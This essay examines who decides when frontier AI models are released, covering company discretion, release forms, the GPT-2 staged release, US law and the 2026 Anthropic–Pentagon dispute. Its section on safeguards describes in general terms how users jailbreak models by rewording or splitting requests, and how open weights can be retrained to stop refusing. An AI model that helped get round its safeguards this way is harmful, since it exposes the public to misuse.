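# Who decides when an AI model is released: company choice and government intervention

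## What is there to decide when a model is released?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single model can write computer code, answer exam questions in law or chemistry, and work through long tasks with little supervision. Building a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. Once the model is finished, someone has to decide whether people outside the company may use it. In the United States, the company itself has mostly made that decision. In 2026 developers held back several models that they could have sold, and in June a federal order led the developer Anthropic to withdraw two that were already on sale.

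For practical purposes, a model is a very large file of numbers called weights (or parameters). They are the strengths of the connections between the model's artificial neurons, which an algorithm adjusts during training each time the model makes a mistake. The weights are what the hundreds of millions paid for. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

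### Forms of release

Release means making a model available to anyone outside the company that built it, whether three partner firms or the whole world. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the options into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Four forms of release are enough to follow the disputes of 2026.

At the closed end, only the company uses the model. This is internal deployment, which strictly speaking is not a release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) stresses that such a model is past the development stage and does real work, but only for the organisation that made it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff heavily used an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and generating data, and that it had no plan to offer the model outside the company, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan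 to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Companies also commonly use models internally before selling them. Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have done so with Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

A developer can instead give access to trusted partners, which are organisations it picks to use the model before the public or in place of the public. In April 2026, Anthropic gave more than 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

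Most people use frontier models only through a chat application or through software that sends requests to a programming interface (an API). The model runs on servers that the developer controls, and customers receive the model's answers but not its weights. This lets the developer log what people ask, limit how much they use the model, fix faults for everyone at once and close accounts.

In the last form of release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, as Meta has done with its Llama models and the Chinese company DeepSeek with R1. People often call these models "open source", but most developers don't release the training data and code, so "open-weight" is more accurate. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model directly, an organisation with sensitive records can run it on its own premises, and speakers of a small language can adapt it without waiting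 for a large company to do so. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes these benefits in detail, though one of the two organisations behind it, Z.AI, publishes open models itself. The *International AI Safety Report*, with evidence up to December 2025, put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

### Which releases can a developer undo?

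A developer can cut off access to a model that people use through servers. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026 and announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it was disabling both models for all customers. It described this as recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Nothing like that is possible with published weights. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users. But anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep it, run it and post it somewhere else, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is no way to roll back every copy. The developer can also no longer monitor how people use the model, and a repaired version helps only those who choose to install it. However, Tse and colleagues point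 out that the largest open models need so much computing power and expertise that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

Whether a developer can reverse a release depends mainly on where the weights are, not on how many people use the model. A developer can withdraw a model the same day if hundreds of millions of people use it through the developer's servers, but may never be able to withdraw one that fifty people have downloaded. This makes "trusted partners" an ambiguous category, because it can include both partners who log in to the developer's servers and partners who receive the weights. Solaiman considered limiting downloads to approved users an unreliable control, since researchers share with colleagues and the developer cannot watch them all. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through its servers, planning to publish the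 weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

Shutting down a model's servers prevents further use, but users keep whatever the model has already produced for them. Other developers can also use a strong model's answers to train a weaker one, a technique called distillation.

A company can publish the weights of a closed model later, but it cannot take back weights it has already published. Discussing the June order, *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) notes that intervening after release may well fail when the model is open. A government that wants to prevent harm from published weights therefore has to act before publication or find some other means.

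### Safeguards, and how they fail

Developers who let outsiders use a model add safeguards. They train it to decline harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for signs of abuse.

These measures help, but none is reliable alone. Users can sometimes still get harmful output by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. Such a bypass is usually called a jailbreak. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from volunteers, and attackers keep finding new weaknesses as developers fix old ones. Some jailbreaks open up only a narrow kind of answer, while universal jailbreaks get past the safeguards across a wide range of requests. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it suspected no company could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic was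 defending its own product, but the independent safety report gives good grounds for the same view.

Developers therefore stack several safeguards, so that an attacker who gets past one may be stopped by another, and they use monitoring to catch what the safeguards miss. This approach assumes that the developer can still monitor and fix the model, which it can't do once others have downloaded the weights. The download doesn't include filters and monitoring that run on the developer's servers, and a skilled user can retrain the model until it no longer refuses any request. Retraining can also weaken the safeguards by accident, as Tse and colleagues report. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more resistant to retraining. The *International AI Safety Report* cites work in which this was up to ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added afterwards,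 though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities.

Releasing a model for download can therefore be reckless even if offering the same model through servers is defensible. Tse and colleagues conclude that open-weight developers should set their danger thresholds lower.

### Whether, when and to whom

A developer with a finished model can decide separately whether to release it, to whom, and when. Model 2 is an example of deciding whether to release, since Anthropic had no plan to release it. Mythos Preview is an example of deciding who gets access. Anthropic made a decision about timing in November 2026, when it decided to pause the general release of new advanced models while its safety and security work caught up, as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

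The questions of *when* and *whether* to release a model can overlap, because it is hard for outsiders to tell a delay without a date from a refusal. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

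In a staged release, the developer decides *when* and *to whom* together, giving access to wider groups in steps, with checks in between. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a version in which a few chosen users start with access through the developer's servers, where faults are easy to fix. The developer then lets in more people. If it publishes the weights at all, it does so last, because that step is irreversible, and only once it is confident that little danger remains.

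The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained only to predict the next word of a text, which was enough for it to write plausible paragraphs on familiar subjects about half the time. OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published only a much smaller version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), co-written by Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, called the decision an experiment that might turn out to be wrong.

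OpenAI then released the rest over nine months. It had started with a 124-million-parameter version in February, and followed with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and finally the full model. Between releases, it looked for misuse on public forums and gave four research institutions access to the larger versions under a legal agreement. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported some discussion of misuse but almost no action, and warned that states and other skilled groups are hard to observe.

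OpenAI's delay may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. The evidence fits both explanations equally well, and there is no comparison case that could separate them. The delay did not keep the model out of others' hands for long. The decision annoyed many researchers, who could not check results without the code and training details, but two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling rebuilt the model by August, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. OpenAI knew of five groups that had done so. By the time it published the full model, others had released larger ones, and OpenAI said it was completing the plan to give the field a test case.

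GPT-2 matters here mostly because OpenAI made the release decision itself. It consulted researchers and spoke about its approach in Congress, but it didn't ask anyone's permission. It suggested that governments monitor the spread and effects of AI so that companies and officials could make better publication decisions. Seven years later, Forrest described Anthropic's withholding of Mythos Preview from the public as a first. That claim is too strong given OpenAI's earlier handling of GPT-2, although Mythos Preview was vastly more capable.

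### What a "right to decide" can mean

Someone who says that a company has the right to decide about release may mean any of three things. The first is a liberty to withhold the model, which means that the company breaks no rule by keeping it to itself. The second is a liberty to release the model, which means that the company breaks no rule by doing so. The third is a claim against the government, which would then have a duty not to interfere with either decision.

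A liberty is much weaker than a claim. A driver may park on a street with no signs, but has no grounds for complaint when the council puts up a sign. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, from April 2026, argued that no regulator could have required Anthropic to hold Mythos Preview back, and that no government could have stopped the company from releasing it widely. Suppose that was right. It would show that Anthropic had a liberty to release that month, and it would show nothing about whether the government was free to change the position. (Two months later the Commerce Department tried, using export controls.)

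Keeping the three apart removes the apparent conflict between a government's power to block releases and a company's freedom to withhold a model. A power to block releases can create only a duty not to release, and a company that withholds its model already complies with that duty. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a government with the broadest possible power to block releases would have had nothing to block. The same is true of any model, however strict the power is, so a person can support both a government veto on releases and a company's freedom to withhold.

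That power constrains the liberty to release. Anthropic wanted to keep selling Fable 5, one of the two models in the June order, and the government objected. Anthropic disputed the order but did not assert the third kind of right in full. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

The opposite conflict arises if an intelligence agency asks for a model that its developer has shown to nobody, and the developer refuses. A power to stop releases would not help the agency, which would need a power to compel access. That power does contradict the developer's liberty to withhold the model, and a company that resisted it would be relying on a claim against interference.

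A rule requiring testing before release is partly a demand for access, because a regulator cannot test a model without access to it. Just Security proposed that the regulator step in only when a developer wants to make a model broadly available. Under that rule, a company unwilling to hand over its model could keep it in-house. According to Scripps News, Amodei asked for more in November 2026, including risk assessments that cover models in internal use. A company could not avoid those assessments by deciding not to release a model.

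The June order also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from the two models. Such an order limits a developer's freedom to use its own model, which is separate from its freedom to withhold the model from others.

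## May a company keep a model to itself?

The argument for letting developers decide has five premises: the developer owns the model, the law imposes no general duty to sell it, the developer knows its risks better than anyone else, withholding it harms nobody who had a claim to it, and many separate decision-makers are safer than one political decision-maker. If true, all five support a freedom to withhold the model, but only some also support a freedom to release it.

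### Ownership and the duty to sell

A developer pays for the computing power, trains the model and keeps the weights on machines it controls. Trade-secret law protects the weights for as long as the developer keeps them secret. (Whether copyright also covers them is unsettled.)

The law can limit what owners do with their property. Speed limits, for example, restrict how people use their own cars. A company that withholds a model, however, is declining to use its property in a particular way, and US law is fairly tolerant of that. In *Continental Paper Bag v. Eastern Paper Bag* (1908), the Supreme Court let a company enforce its patent on a bag-making machine even though the company had never used the invention.

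Critics can also point out that developers trained their models on text that millions of other people wrote. That might be a good reason to pay those people, but it is less clear why it would entitle them, or anyone else, to use the finished model.

The rule on selling comes from *United States v. Colgate* (1919). Colgate, a soap maker, refused to supply dealers who sold below the prices it wanted, and the government prosecuted it under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. The Supreme Court sided with Colgate, holding that a private manufacturer may choose its customers freely as long as it isn't trying to create or maintain a monopoly. This "Colgate doctrine" protects a developer that sells its model to nobody, or only to partners it chooses.

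The exception for monopolies is narrow. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a company that owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen and had stopped offering a profitable joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court placed that case at or near the outer limit of liability. A frontier developer that has several strong rivals and refuses to sell a model it has never sold is in a very different position from the Aspen company. Its legal position would be weaker if it had pulled far ahead of everyone else and then cut off customers who had begun to compete with it.

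So the first two premises describe current law mostly accurately. But a critic can accept both and still argue that Congress should change the law, so the argument against changing it depends on the other three premises.

### Knowledge and motive

Before release, only the developer has watched the model fail in hundreds of internal tests, and outsiders see only what the developer chooses to show them. But Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that private companies should not be the only ones deciding what is "safe enough". They cite Google, which reported in 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview model had crossed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google had chosen the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it and decided what to do next. Regulators don't let food and drug makers be the sole judges of safety, even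 though those companies also know their own products best.

This objection is much stronger against a decision to release a model than against a decision to withhold it, because a company stands to earn money by calling its model safe enough. Calling a model too dangerous to sell usually means giving up revenue, which makes that claim more believable.

Still, a company may also have commercial reasons to withhold a model. It may lack the computing power to serve a popular model. It may want to stop rivals from training their own systems on the model's answers, or to use the model to build the next one while competitors do without. Saying that a product is too powerful to sell is also good advertising. Outsiders can't easily distinguish these motives from real concern. For example, Anthropic's staff used the unreleased Model 2 heavily while nobody else could, which is consistent with both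 caution and a desire to keep the company's best tool to itself.

A defender of private choice might reply that motives are irrelevant, since a shop may close on Sundays for any reason. This supports the company's right to withhold a model, but it gives up the argument that the developer should decide because of its special knowledge of the risks. A developer acting on commercial motives isn't using that knowledge. A better reply is that independent evaluators can check the developer's safety claims while the developer keeps the decision. If the evaluators find little danger, the company may still withhold the model, but it can no longer claim credit for caution.

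### Who loses when a model stays private?

Hospitals, banks and water companies depend on software that may contain security flaws, but most could not use Claude Mythos Preview to search their own systems for them. Just Security noted reports in April 2026 that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos and other Anthropic models. If attackers can use the model while most defenders can't, the restriction helps attackers, which is the opposite of what its supporters want.

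Anthropic's answer was Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected partners access to the model and to which it committed $100 million. The partners included large technology companies and cybersecurity vendors, according to Mondaq (2026). When one of them fixes a widely used product, it protects many people who never used the model. But this does little for a hospital running old, custom-built software. The selected companies also gained months of practice with a tool that their competitors lacked.

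A defender of private choice can accept all of this and still say that nobody was wronged. The hospital had no claim to Mythos before Anthropic built it, and finishing the training didn't give the hospital one. Similarly, under US common law, a bystander generally has no duty to rescue a stranger.

That seems right about existing claims, but it doesn't show that the losses are small, or that a legislature would be wrong to create a claim if they became large enough. Suppose one company held the only tool that could find a flaw in the software running every power grid, and refused to let anyone use it. Nobody else would have a claim to the tool, but very few people would think that settled whether the company should be allowed to withhold it.

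### Many deciders or one?

A single political authority with power over releases can make a mistake that binds everyone, and it can use that power to reward friends and punish critics. If ten companies decide separately, one company's excessive caution does the public little harm, because another will probably offer something similar.

The usual objection to letting a company decide is that it leaves unelected executives in charge of public safety. Just Security wrote that Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview left people relieved but not protected. Most people affected by a company's decision have no vote in it, and they can't remove its executives the way voters can remove a government that makes bad decisions about safety.

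The risk of a mistaken release also grows with the number of developers who can each decide alone. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its own model safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases its model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic member of a group decides for everyone because any member can act alone. Real developers use similar tests and probably make similar mistakes, so the chance would be lower than 41%, though still above 10% unless their mistakes always coincided.

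Having many companies decide separately therefore protects the public when one of them wrongly withholds a model, but exposes it to harm when one wrongly releases a model. This is a decent reason to let companies decide to withhold models, but a poor one for letting them decide to release them. The worry about unelected executives also applies more to release, because an executive who releases a dangerous model imposes a new risk on strangers, while one who withholds it mostly leaves their situation unchanged.

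### What directors owe their shareholders

Withholding a finished model costs money, and the money belongs partly to shareholders. Could they sue?

Shareholders could sue over a delayed release, but they would rarely win under Delaware law, which governs many large US companies. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware judges don't second-guess directors who informed themselves, had no personal stake and acted in good faith. A board can easily say that a delay protects the company from lawsuits, lost customers or a ruinous accident. It risks losing only if it disclaims the shareholders' interest altogether. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence at the classified-advertising site craigslist because the directors had adopted it to preserve the site's community character and had not shown that it served shareholder value.

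Anthropic is a public-benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Directors of such a company can openly say that they are giving up profit for public safety. The law treats them as having met the balancing duty if their decision was informed and disinterested, and if a person of sound judgment could have approved it.

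This status lets directors withhold a dangerous model, but the public cannot make them do so. The directors owe no enforceable duty to people outside the company. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Two per cent of a company worth over a trillion dollars is more than $20 billion, so the listing greatly reduced the shareholding needed to sue, though it did not make such a suit easier to win. A shareholder could also sue on the ground that the board gave safety too little weight.

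### Delaying alone and delaying together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It doesn't apply to a company that decides by itself to delay a model, because the company hasn't made an agreement with anyone. If Anthropic and OpenAI promised each other that neither would release a new model before the spring, they would be competitors agreeing to restrict what they sell, which antitrust law treats more harshly than almost anything else.

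Good intentions might not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument, reasoning that Congress had decided in favour of competition and that competitors can't escape the Sherman Act by claiming that competition is itself dangerous.

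In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest US carmakers for allegedly conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled without a trial. A judge might care that AI developers would be delaying a possible hazard rather than a safety improvement, but the settlement gives little guidance on how much that would matter.

Developers can still share information about dangers and develop common tests, which courts would probably assess by weighing the benefits against any harm to competition. They can also ask the Justice Department to say in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. An agreed pause is therefore legally possible, but the companies would be much safer from such claims if the government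 were involved.

### What can government compel?

A government could order a developer to release a model to the public, to supply it to the state, or to drop limits on how the state uses models it already has. A company could comply with any one of these demands and still refuse the others. The main US dispute of 2026 was about limits on use and began with a product the government was already buying.

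US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the usage policy for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, which were only contract terms.

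In autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was never written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

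The Pentagon held that it, not a private company, must decide which functions its AI tools can safely perform. The argument is serious because elected leaders answer for military decisions, the law already restricts what they may do, and a commander can't stop in the middle of an operation to consult a supplier. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy itself.

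At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. This account comes from an Anthropic executive who attended the meeting, but the government did not dispute it in court.

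### What the Defense Production Act reaches

Title I of the Act lets the President require a company to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence, and to perform them before its other work. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. The Act was written with steel and ammunition in mind, and each of the three demands raises different problems when applied to an AI model.

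The Act is poorly suited to ordering a company to release a model to the public, because its power over civilian distribution is meant for shortages, and selling a model to everyone would be an odd response to a shortage. The first title concerns supplies for national defence. The President may use it to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and critical, and that it cannot otherwise be obtained without serious disruption.

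An order to supply the state fits much better, at least for a product the company already sells. If Anthropic had stopped selling Claude to the Pentagon while serving other customers, the government could have made a strong case for a compulsory order. It would be harder to compel a company to supply a model that nobody outside the company has used. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject a compulsory order for an item it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. A model like Model 2 would seem to qualify. But the executive branch can rewrite this regulation, and the government might argue that the supplier's right to reject orders doesn't limit its separate power to allocate services.

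The hardest case is an order to drop limits on use, which Hegseth threatened. The regulations let a supplier reject a buyer who won't meet its regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was such a term, and that the Pentagon already had looser terms than ordinary customers. The government could have answered that "terms of sale" means price and payment, and that a supplier can't use contract terms to defeat an order that Congress authorised.

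It would also have mattered whether the limits were in the contract or in the model's training. Dropping a contract term requires no engineering, so the Pentagon would have been asking for the same product under different conditions. If the model had learned in training to refuse a task, Anthropic would have had to retrain it, and could have objected that the Act requires companies to deliver what they produce but doesn't require them to invent something else. Free-speech law might give it another objection. No court has had to rule on these arguments, because Hegseth carried out the other threat.

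### The designation

President Trump posted an order at 3:47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Departments such as the Pentagon had six months to make the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Read literally, the announcement would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer with military contracts from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

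The Pentagon's formal designation of the company as a threat to national security followed on 3 March and was narrower, covering Pentagon procurement. Yet the next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract to say he thought they were "very close here".

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The outcome depended largely on a few words in those statutes. Section 3252 of the military procurement code, which dates from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a national-security system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

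### Two courts, two answers

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures provisionally in March and permanently on 27 August. She gave three grounds, and each was sufficient alone, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). She ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, that it had imposed what amounted to a permanent ban without prior notice or a hearing, and that it had misused section 3252, which requires the target to be something like a saboteur.

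The government's technical case had mostly failed by then. Its only written justification was a four-page memo in which Michael suggested that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The district court found that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new model before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

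Lin also thought that the threat to use the Defense Production Act undermined the designation, since using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before Hegseth called it a danger. The threat is good evidence about motive, but it doesn't quite contradict the designation, because an army can depend heavily on a supplier it distrusts, and the dependence makes the distrust more worrying. Better evidence is that Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting and said nothing about it being insecure.

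The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, considered the 2018 statute and reached the opposite result, upholding the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. In April it had refused to suspend the designation during the case, reasoning that financial harm to one company weighed less than judicial interference with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

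Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude, in the ordinary sense of the word, when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. The 2018 statute doesn't require a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that Katsas had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant. The majority also rejected the free-speech claim. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and in the majority's view it lost its place because it refused a contract term.

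Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, she argued that "otherwise manipulate" should mean something similarly hostile or deceptive because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She warned that, on the majority's reading, the government could designate as a supply-chain risk any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction the government dislikes. The article adds that a software company that can cut off customers for not paying their bills might count as one.

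Henderson's argument about breadth seems stronger, because almost every software supplier shapes what its product will do. The plain word "manipulate" and the contrast with the narrower 2010 statute support the majority's reading, but its factual basis looks weaker. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority relied on Anthropic's control over training and its theoretical ability to push updates, although the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. A customer that tests each new version before installing it is fairly well protected against an unwelcome update.

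The case was still open in late November 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

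In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said on television on 20 November that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk because its terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. That list is broader than the two restrictions in the California court's account of the negotiations.

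### The price of refusing

Neither court decided that the government can take a model from its developer or force the developer to rewrite a contract. Even the Pentagon's supporters don't necessarily claim such a power. Thayer (2026) defended the designation in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, but accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected to a supplier staying in a critical role while reserving control over lawful military uses. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whatever AI vendor it likes, so both sides agree that either party can refuse to do business with the other.

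They disagree about how severely the government may penalise a company for refusing. Losing one contract is an ordinary business risk, but losing every customer that works for the military, as Hegseth first announced, could make the legal freedom to refuse almost worthless. The surviving designation falls between the two, and would do the most harm to companies that depend on defence work. A developer that sells nothing to the government has little to fear from exclusion, unless its other customers have government contracts.

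The government has also tried to settle in advance what limits companies can place on its use of AI. In January, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, and Mondaq described proposed procurement terms that would give the government similarly free use of the AI tools it buys. A company can avoid such terms by not selling to the government, but it can no longer expect to negotiate them away in each contract.

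On 5 June 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs national-security agencies to work with developers to give agency staff broad access to the strongest frontier models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as guidance on speeding up the use of AI. A presidential memorandum can instruct officials, but it can't by itself oblige a private company to hand anything over, so an agency would still need a statute such as the Defense Production Act to compel a company that refused.

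In practice, agencies have gained access by asking for it. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before any outside partner received it, and later gave government partners access. The California court cited news reports from April that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy the model. At that time, Anthropic was withholding Mythos from the public, and the Pentagon was defending in court its claim that the company was a national security risk.

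## How have AI companies used their freedom to withhold and delay?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too powerful for public release. In internal tests, the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws without human help, according to The Next Web. Later that year, OpenAI, Google and Meta each held back either a whole model or a few of a model's abilities. In November, Anthropic put off training a new model.

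### Restricting the users or restricting the model

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected partners a head start in repairing flaws, although the White House later refused to let it expand the programme. In June, Anthropic instead released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and withheld Mythos 5, the version without them, because of the cyber risk. The public could therefore use a model of this kind about two months after Anthropic had refused to sell one. But the Center for AI Safety argued in *AISN #75* that Fable 5 could also endanger national security if users can easily jailbreak it.

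OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reported that the model launched on September 3 and that paid ChatGPT users and API customers would get it within a week. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI planned to give the full cyber abilities only to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

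Blocking an ability protects the public less than withholding the model does, because a good enough jailbreak may still get the model to use it. OpenAI said that Astra resisted jailbreaks better than its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, but that doesn't show whether Astra resists them well enough. Still, blocking only the ability lets a very large number of people use the rest of the model for ordinary work.

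### What the companies' own rules require

Both companies have written policies that are supposed to guide these decisions. Each lists abilities that could lead to a catastrophe, sets a threshold for each ability, tests new models against the thresholds, and states in advance which safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. Committing early helps because the company doesn't yet know how much money a particular model could earn. However, the company judges itself, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, and it can change the policy later.

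OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds for cybersecurity in its April 2025 version, and Critical is the higher one. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach it. A model qualifies if, with tools but without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Once a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model, and must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

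OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September and released it two days later. The framework allowed this, because it requires safeguards for Critical models but doesn't forbid their release. By late October, OpenAI had released another Critical model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, and set its API price at half that of the previous Terra. OpenAI gave copying invoices into accounting software as an example of a good use for the model.

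A critic could say that the word "Critical" had lost its force within two months. OpenAI could reply that the framework had worked as intended, since Terra kept the protections built for Astra. The strength of that reply depends on how well the protections work, which OpenAI itself judges.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Policy. PC Gamer reported that in earlier versions, Anthropic promised to stop deploying models or training larger, more capable ones if its models approached dangerous thresholds before adequate safety measures were ready. In February 2026, Anthropic published a third version without that promise. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that it would "no longer abide by" the commitment, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The new version commits the company only to matching its competitors' safety efforts.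 Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He has a point, because if one careful company stops while careless ones continue, the world may be in about as much danger as before, and the careful company will have less money and influence to reduce it. But every other developer can make the same argument about Anthropic, and if each company will pause only when the others do, none will. A company also has the least need of a promise to pause when it is comfortably ahead, because it then has the least to lose by pausing.

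Judging by these cases, the written policies poorly predicted which models the public would get. About six weeks after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, and OpenAI kept selling models above its highest cyber threshold. The policies may have had more influence on each model's safeguards. They are also easy to change. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

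### What became of GPT-6.1 Astra?

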